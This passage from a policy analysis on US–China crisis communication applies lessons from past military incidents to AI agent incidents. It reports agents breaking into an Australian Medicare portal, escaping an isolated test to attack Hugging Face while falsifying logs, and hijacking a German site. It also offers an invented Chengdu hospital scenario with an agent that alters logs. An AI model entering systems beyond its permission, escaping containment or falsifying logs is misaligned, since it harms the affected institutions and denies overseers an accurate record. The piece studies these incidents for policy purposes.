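Swaine also wants both sides to tell each other when and where any military accident happened, what occurred and whether anyone was hurt. One simulation shows why this could matter. The organisers told the Chinese team that the PLA had accidentally shot down an American reconnaissance plane during a live-fire drill, but did not tell the American team. In their first call, the Chinese said little about the cause because they assumed the Americans already knew. The Americans thought the Chinese were hiding something and began to wonder whether the attack had been deliberate. The Chinese team explained only when the Americans asked directly.

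Swaine proposes the two-tier dialogue to address the seatbelt problem. Chinese officials want to discuss preventing crises, by which they mostly mean fewer American patrols and less support for Taiwan, while American officials want to discuss managing crises and resist putting their own policies on the agenda. With two tiers, each side would get the discussion it wants. The two militaries have tried something similar before. The separate policy dialogue of 2005 did not end the arguments over the agenda of the maritime talks. In late 2020, according to a former American official, the two militaries agreed to link all their defence dialogues in a single system meant to balance both sides' concerns. It was unclear whether Beijing had fully accepted the system, and it did not prevent the cancellations of 2022. Swaine admits that his version would be difficult and slow to set up.

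Freeman and McFarland are sceptical of any plan that depends on formal channels. They observe that Beijing likes to negotiate such channels after a crisis to repair relations, then suspends them in the next one. A headquarters link staffed all night at both ends would still fail if the Chinese officer had orders not to talk. They prefer contacts that are less tempting to cancel, modelled on the low-profile talks that American and Chinese diplomats began in the 1950s and kept up until Henry Kissinger's visit to China in 1971, although the two governments did not recognise each other. They also suggest attaching a non-political coordinator for China to the National Security Council, who would stay in place when presidents changed.

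Swaine and his critics largely agree on the value of unofficial contacts, and the record partly supports them. Ambassador Prueher relied on intermediaries close to Jiang in 2001, and the Pentagon heard about Chinese fears through unofficial contacts in 2020. But such contacts depend on Chinese intermediaries who feel safe talking to Americans, and Xi's purges have made those conversations riskier. Freeman and McFarland also complain that Washington has severely weakened institutions that used to host these exchanges, including the US Institute of Peace, where both used to work.

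The guidelines have come closest to acceptance. American and Chinese participants agreed on them in unofficial talks, and officials from the two defence establishments discussed many of them in their crisis communications working group. As of August 2026 the governments had not reached a final agreement. The Quincy Institute recommends that Washington adopt guidelines even without an agreement. An American president could decide alone not to treat a slow Chinese reply as a hostile act, and to let Chinese leaders settle their position before he calls. He would still have to wait for news, as Washington did in 2001, when it went twelve hours without word of 24 missing Americans.

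## What the record implies for restraint on AI

After the EP-3 collision in 2001, Washington at least knew that a plane and its crew were missing. But when an AI agent broke into an Australian government website on 19 June 2026, neither the government nor the company running the agent seems to have known for almost two months. An agent is a program, built on an AI model, that works through a task by itself, for example by searching the web and writing and running code. Several agents entered or attacked other people's systems in 2026. None of the cases below set Washington against Beijing, but they show how slowly news of such an incident can travel.

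### The agent incidents of 2026

In the Australian case, OpenAI had asked an internal model that lacked the usual safeguards of its public models to research medical spending. The model first tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute, then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It retrieved public and non-public files, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patient records. The dates below come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which recounts emails and text messages that a minister released in November.

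| Event | Date in Australia | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| The agent enters the portal | 19 June | 0 |
| OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach, after reviewing past agent runs | By 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 10 September | 83 |
| Agency staff see the email | 11 September | 84 |
| Staff confirm the weakness and take the portal offline | 15 September | 88 |
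| The prime minister's office hears of it | 19 September | 92 |

Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* dates the breach to 18 June, so its count of the days until the email is one day longer. OpenAI said it spent the four weeks between discovering the breach and sending the email "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The email went to a public inbox that staff checked once a day and that also attracted hoaxes. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about the delay but also said investigators would ask why the government's own systems had missed the breach.

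These delays were far longer than most of those in past US–China crises, such as the 12 hours of silence after the EP-3 collision and the five days before Jiang took Clinton's call in 1999. But in those cases both governments knew within hours that something had happened, and the delay came from the difficulty of getting someone to talk. In the Medicare case nobody refused to talk, and most of the 83 days passed before anyone who could have raised the alarm knew there was a reason to. A hotline between OpenAI and Canberra would have shortened the delay by nine days at most, unless a rule had also required the company to use it sooner.

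In July Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, was the first to notice that an autonomous agent system had attacked it. It announced the attack but did not identify the source. Days later OpenAI confirmed that its models were responsible and had escaped from an isolated test, according to *OpenAI autonomous AI agent escaped security test and hacked Hugging Face* (2026). VOA, citing Reuters, says nearly 700 agents took part and tried to hide what they had done by falsifying logs, the records investigators use to reconstruct an attack.

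Some AI agent activity has no confirmed source. In *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) found that agents had aggressively probed sites belonging to the White House, the Department of War and other agencies, but found no sign that the agents had obtained anything secret. Transluce, the research lab that published the findings, said some of the activity was "not clearly attributable to OpenAI", according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data*.

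Chinese companies seem to have the same problem. According to Inc. Russia, a business news site, an international group of researchers reported that more than a dozen AI agents running on Tencent's cloud service made about 2,800 attempts to get into Amap, a mapping service owned by Tencent's rival Alibaba, between 28 September and 8 October. The agents were apparently trying to answer questions such as which entrance to use at a particular site. Almost all the attempts failed early. The agents presumably used Chinese models, but the researchers could not tell which model was involved, and neither company commented.

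Global Times' *Chinese security authorities warn of evolving risks as AI agents hijack website* summarises an article by the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, about OpenAI agents that took over a German programmers' site in May and June. The agents posted more than 10,000 messages, including tips on cheating in tests and evading restrictions. The ministry criticised the companies involved for not disclosing the details promptly, although they had spotted the activity within weeks. It treated the episode as a failure of AI safety and did not accuse Washington of ordering it. Chinese investigators are therefore aware that an American agent can do things no American intended, but they might be less ready to accept that explanation if the victim were Chinese.

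### What a rival can see and recognise

A tacit rule can work only if each side can see and recognise its limits, each government can control the people who must follow it, and both sides benefit. How far AI meets these conditions depends on what the two governments want to restrain. They might limit its military use, slow its development, or agree on how to behave after an incident.

Military use of AI is very hard to observe, because a strike chosen by a machine looks the same from outside as one chosen by an officer. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither government has explained how the understanding Bessent described would work. During a war, an American commander who suspected that Chinese drones were picking their own targets would have no way to check, and would have a strong reason to let his own drones do the same.

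Outsiders can see only part of the pace of development. Satellites can photograph a large data centre, and sales records show where some chips went, but neither reveals whether the machines are training a new model or serving customers. Outsiders usually learn what a model can do only after its release, and the Medicare agent ran on an internal model. OpenAI took nearly eight weeks to find that agent's break-in even though it had its own records to search, and a foreign government looking for a secret training run would have much less evidence.

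Conduct after an incident is the easiest of the three to check, because both sides can record whether and when a warning arrived. The exception is an incident that the victim does not detect, since the government responsible may be tempted to say nothing. If the victim finds out later, as Australia did, the delay itself becomes a grievance.

Some possible limits are also much clearer than others. "Tell us within 24 hours of finding out" sets a definite deadline, although lawyers could dispute when a company found out. "Slow down" is much vaguer. A limit on the computing power used to train a model would be clearer, but it would need constant revision because better methods let companies do more with the same chips. In military use, the Lima statement on nuclear decisions gives a recognisable limit, whereas Bessent's "major military operation" could mean almost anything.

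### Companies, governments and shared benefits

The armed forces of both countries answer to their governments, even if some pilots have behaved recklessly. But private companies build the most advanced American AI, and they can take risks that no official has approved. The companies also do not fully control their agents. OpenAI said of the Australian case, "Our models took actions we did not intend." If an American president promised Beijing that no American agent would enter a Chinese system, keeping that promise would depend on the companies' engineers and on software those engineers do not fully understand.

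Washington has been reluctant to tighten its control over AI companies. On the day he met Xi in September, Trump wrote, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Justice Department), Roytburg reports. Prosecutors can punish a company after an incident, but they are a poor way to assure another state of how it will behave. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the UN Security Council that his company had slowed its development before and would do so again. This may make an accident less likely, but it is not AI restraint between states, since OpenAI could change its mind without consulting either government.

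Chinese officials may also misjudge how much control Washington has over American companies. In 2009 a Chinese fisheries official directed civilian trawlers against the *Impeccable*. A government that uses civilian boats in this way could easily suspect that an American company's AI agent was working for American intelligence.

The last condition is that both sides gain from restraint, and they probably wouldn't gain from slowing AI development. The leader would give up part of its advantage, and the country behind would agree to stay behind. According to The Straits Times, Bessent called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that he said hackers were using. If officials believe that, they will see a slower pace as a danger. Both sides have more to gain from keeping people in charge of nuclear weapons, because neither wants a war started by a faulty program.

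Prompt warnings could also help both sides, since either country could be the victim. Most of the published cases involve American agents, so the benefit may look unequal at first, with Washington giving most of the warnings. That imbalance may only reflect that American companies publish more, and the Amap case suggests it would not last. Beijing may also raise a version of its old objection to rules at sea, that if a quick warning excuses an intrusion, American companies may take less trouble to prevent the next one.

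Conduct after an incident therefore comes closest to meeting the conditions for a tacit rule, and the pace of development is furthest from meeting them. Even so, Washington and Beijing would need several incidents to form a habit of warning each other, and the first could be serious.

### A hypothetical: the hospital in Chengdu

This example is invented. At 11 p.m. on a Friday in China, which is Friday morning in California, an American company is testing an unreleased model. While looking for data on stroke treatment, one of its agents gets into the network of a large hospital in Chengdu, changes some settings to keep its access, and shuts down the systems for patient records and laboratory results.

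For the first six hours, hospital staff know only that their computers have stopped. Doctors write notes by hand, and ambulances go elsewhere. The managers suspect criminals who want a ransom. The company doesn't know anything is wrong, because the test appears to be running normally. Neither government has a reason to call the other.

Between hours 6 and 24, investigators in Chengdu find that the intruder came through rented servers in the United States and altered the logs, as the agents in the Hugging Face attack had tried to do. To them, this looks like the work of a professional spy. Then a patient dies after a delayed operation.

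The death changes who in Beijing hears about the case. According to the Quincy Institute, the head of the Communist Party's Central Foreign Affairs Office would probably decide whether to inform Xi Jinping, and one well-informed Chinese contact said Xi would probably become involved only if someone had died or shots had been fired. As in past crises, lower-ranking officials will be reluctant to speak to Washington until the leaders agree on who is to blame.

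The AI incident channel does not yet help in this case. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that Bessent has said either side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its own models. But the side that should send the warning does not know that its model is involved. Beijing has good reason to ask, but neither of the September texts provides a way for the victim to do so.

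**Hours 24 to 48.** American officials have read about the hospital in the Chinese press but have no reason to connect it with an American company. On Saturday evening in California, an engineer notices strange entries in the test records and tells her manager. The company's lawyers want to be certain before anyone admits to a death.

Under a 2025 California law, the company may have to report the incident within 24 hours. The law covers large developers and incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The report would go to the state government, and no published rule covers passing it on to Beijing. The company could also write to the hospital directly, but the message might go unread over a weekend.

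Meanwhile, the evidence of an attack seems to grow. The target was a hospital, the intruder covered its tracks, the servers were American, and Washington has said nothing. If the PLA has just held an exercise near Taiwan, the timing looks deliberate too. In 1999, Chinese leaders had less evidence than this when they decided, on the first morning, that the Belgrade bombing was intentional.

Beijing's search for the culprit could then frighten Washington, because Chinese intelligence would look for the attackers inside American networks. American officials, still unaware of their own country's agent, would see Chinese hackers entering sensitive systems for no obvious reason. The Quincy Institute reports that in simulations Chinese leaders might not understand how threatening such spying looks in a crisis, especially when it reaches power grids or other critical infrastructure. Analysts on both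 sides may also be using AI to interpret events, and the institute warns that these tools can leave leaders less time to decide and make them too confident in a machine's assessment.

On Sunday, between hours 48 and 72, the company tells the White House. Washington can then send an alert through the AI incident channel, if it is staffed, or request a call on the Defense Telephone Link, which gives the other side 48 hours or more to respond. It would have to persuade Chinese leaders that a program had disabled a hospital by mistake and falsified the traces it left, and that the American government had not known for two days. The account would be true, but it would sound no more plausible than the American explanation that China's embassy in Belgrade was bombed because of a wrong address.

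Beijing would probably demand an apology, an investigation and punishment, as it did in 1999. Washington could offer the agent's records as proof, but they would also show what the company's newest model can do. If Washington withheld them, Chinese leaders would have another reason to suspect a lie.

One short message at hour 10 might have changed these three days. Suppose a duty officer in Beijing could have sent Washington the address of the suspicious servers and asked whose they were. The American duty officer would not have known, but could have replied at once that Washington was checking, and then asked every large AI company to search its records. The company might then have found and stopped its agent on the first day, and could have helped the hospital recover. Chinese leaders would still have been angry about the death, but they would have known that Washington had helped find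 the cause.

### Written rules

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a staged agreement with written rules. The United States and China would first monitor AI developments, share information, and track chips and research so they could later verify limits. They would then open secure channels between senior AI and cybersecurity officials and notify each other before training runs or deployments above an agreed size.

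The best argument for this approach is that it would provide two things a tacit rule on AI would lack. Notice of large training runs would let each side see some of what the other was doing, and an agreed threshold would be easier to recognise than a promise to be careful. In its commentary on the November dialogue, Yuyuan Tantian called for similarly firm terms for reporting incidents.

Washington and Beijing already have many written rules, and Chinese officials ignored several of them when they were angry. This is weaker evidence against written rules on AI than it seems, because the earlier rules set no firm deadlines and gave neither side a means of checking. The median line is stronger evidence, since it was clear and visible on radar and China still abandoned it once it gained little from keeping to it. Notices of training runs could fail in the same way, and Beijing may see the tracking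 of chips as a new form of the export controls it opposes. A duty to report incidents requires much less, so it has a better chance of lasting.

### Technical contacts first

Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that the two governments need a habit of talking before the first crisis. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) offers the precedent of nuclear safety, on which Washington and Moscow cooperated to prevent unintended detonations even though nuclear weapons were at the centre of their rivalry. Scientists could begin with similar subjects, where an accident would hurt everyone and the talks would not have to cover Taiwan.

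Many of the contacts already exist. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) reports that American and Chinese researchers work together more than those of any other two countries, including on AI safety. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the easiest first step was to discuss how each country saw the risks. Such discussions could also establish whom to call in an emergency, which no official text has yet done.

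Military talks in 2026 give this position some support. The two defence departments held the fourth meeting of their crisis communication working group in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and their officers discussed safety at sea in Shanghai later that month. Song Zhongping, a Chinese military commentator, said in Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) that the two militaries should regularly refine their rules and improve communication.

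The same talks also show how easily a habit can break. China suspended the maritime meetings in 2022, even though the agreement behind them was more than two decades old. Governments may be less tempted to cancel contacts between scientists, which carry less political weight. But for the same reason, a Chinese professor who believes an American explanation may be unable to get it to anyone with influence over policy.

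### Deterrence when the channels fail

A pessimist would say that Beijing will probably not answer the AI channel either, so Washington should rely on its strength. Bessent comes close to this view when he calls the American lead the best defence, though he also supports the channel. The record offers one good argument for relying on strength. After the American carriers arrived in 1996, Chinese planners had to assume that Washington would fight for Taiwan, and this affected their plans more than any hotline ever did.

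But deterrence works on people who are choosing whether to attack. In the Chengdu example nobody chose to attack, so no threat from Beijing could have stopped the agent. A firm Chinese promise to retaliate for attacks on hospitals would have made the third day more dangerous. Retaliation also requires knowing whom to punish, and researchers could not tell who was behind some of the agents on American government websites.

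Better defences would guard against accidents more effectively than threats would. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, told the Security Council that his team had tried to defend itself with closed American models, but their safeguards blocked the work. The team used an open Chinese model instead, Roytburg reports. Hospitals in both countries would benefit from tools that work in an emergency, and either government could provide them without the other's permission.

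### Doubts about the military comparison

A rule about keeping warships 150 metres apart has no obvious equivalent for AI agents. Unlike a destroyer, which flies a flag, belongs to a navy and can be in only one place, an agent may run in hundreds of copies on rented computers in a third country, for a company whose own government does not know what it is doing. The victims in 2026 included an Australian agency, a German website and a private company, and a channel between Washington and Beijing would not have helped any of these three.

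*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) looks to other dangerous industries instead. It proposes that AI companies quickly report incidents to a government agency, briefly describing what happened, the effects and the steps already taken. The agency would then coordinate efforts to contain the harm. American nuclear plants already have to notify their regulator within 1 to 24 hours, depending on how serious the incident is. A company spokesperson quoted by Inc. Russia on the Amap case similarly said that control over agents matters more than whether a model is Chinese or American.

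This criticism is right about prevention, since diplomats cannot make software safe and the quickest warnings will come from companies and regulators. It is less convincing about the days after an accident. A safety engineer could have explained the errors behind the Belgrade bombing, but could hardly have convinced Chinese leaders. The comparison with military encounters is weakest for the pace of AI development, because there is no equivalent of an aircraft intercept for either side to avoid.

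Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that experts still lacked concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start or widen a war. "We should do this homework before paying a terrible price," he said. Until experts develop those scenarios, the military record will remain the main guide to how the two governments treat bad news from each other.

### Proposals that answer a known failure

Several proposals would deal with a particular breakdown in the record or in the Medicare case.

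| What went wrong | Proposal | What it would leave unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| In 2001 Chinese officials would not speak until their leaders had a position | Automatic notification, which needs no leader's consent at the time | Leaders could still refuse to talk |
| In 2009 nobody picked up the telephone | A desk staffed day and night, with frequent tests | Staff might have orders not to reply |
| OpenAI waited about four weeks after finding the Medicare breach | A legal deadline for companies to report | The weeks before a company notices |
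| OpenAI's email sat in a public inbox | A named contact in each government | A contact with no authority to act |
| In 1999 Chinese leaders did not believe the American explanation | Preserved records that both sides can examine | Companies' and governments' secrets |
| In 2022 Beijing cancelled the maritime talks | Incident alerts that continue when other talks stop | A decision to cut off the alerts too |

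Automatic notification is the most promising option, because it avoids the decision that has most often caused delay. The leaders would consent once, when they signed the agreement. After that, duty staff would have to send a short form whenever an incident passed an agreed threshold, and a computer at the other end would confirm receipt. The form would give the time, the systems affected and the steps taken so far. It would contain no apology or statement of blame, so a government could send it without taking a position on who was at fault.

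Advance notification has some Chinese support. The Quincy Institute reports that Chinese players in its simulations wanted early agreement on a few principles, including full information and notification before either side acted. China also gave notice of its missile test in September 2024, which shows that it can warn Washington when it chooses to.

Such a system would have helped in some past crises. In 2001 Washington could have learned through it within an hour or two that the EP-3's crew were alive. In January 2023 China could have used it to warn that a balloon was drifting towards Alaska, though it might not have been honest about the balloon's purpose. The system would have done little in 1999, when Chinese leaders had heard the American explanation and rejected it, or in August 2022, when Beijing meant its exercises as a message.

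The threshold for an alert would be hard to set. The American proposal of September covered incidents affecting national security, but Services Australia at first rated the Medicare breach as having a low impact, so a similar American or Chinese case might never be reported through the channel. If the governments set the threshold much lower, every probe of a public website would produce an alert, and duty officers might check them only once a day. A simple test would be whether an agent had entered a closed system in the other country or disrupted an essential service there.

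The first notice would often be wrong. Officials on Hainan sent Beijing five different reports about the EP-3, and an early alert about an AI agent would probably be just as confused. The form would need to allow corrections, and each government would have to accept that a changed account does not prove the other lied. Either government could still switch the system off in anger, but if the two computers exchanged a test message every hour, the other government would know within the hour that it had lost contact.
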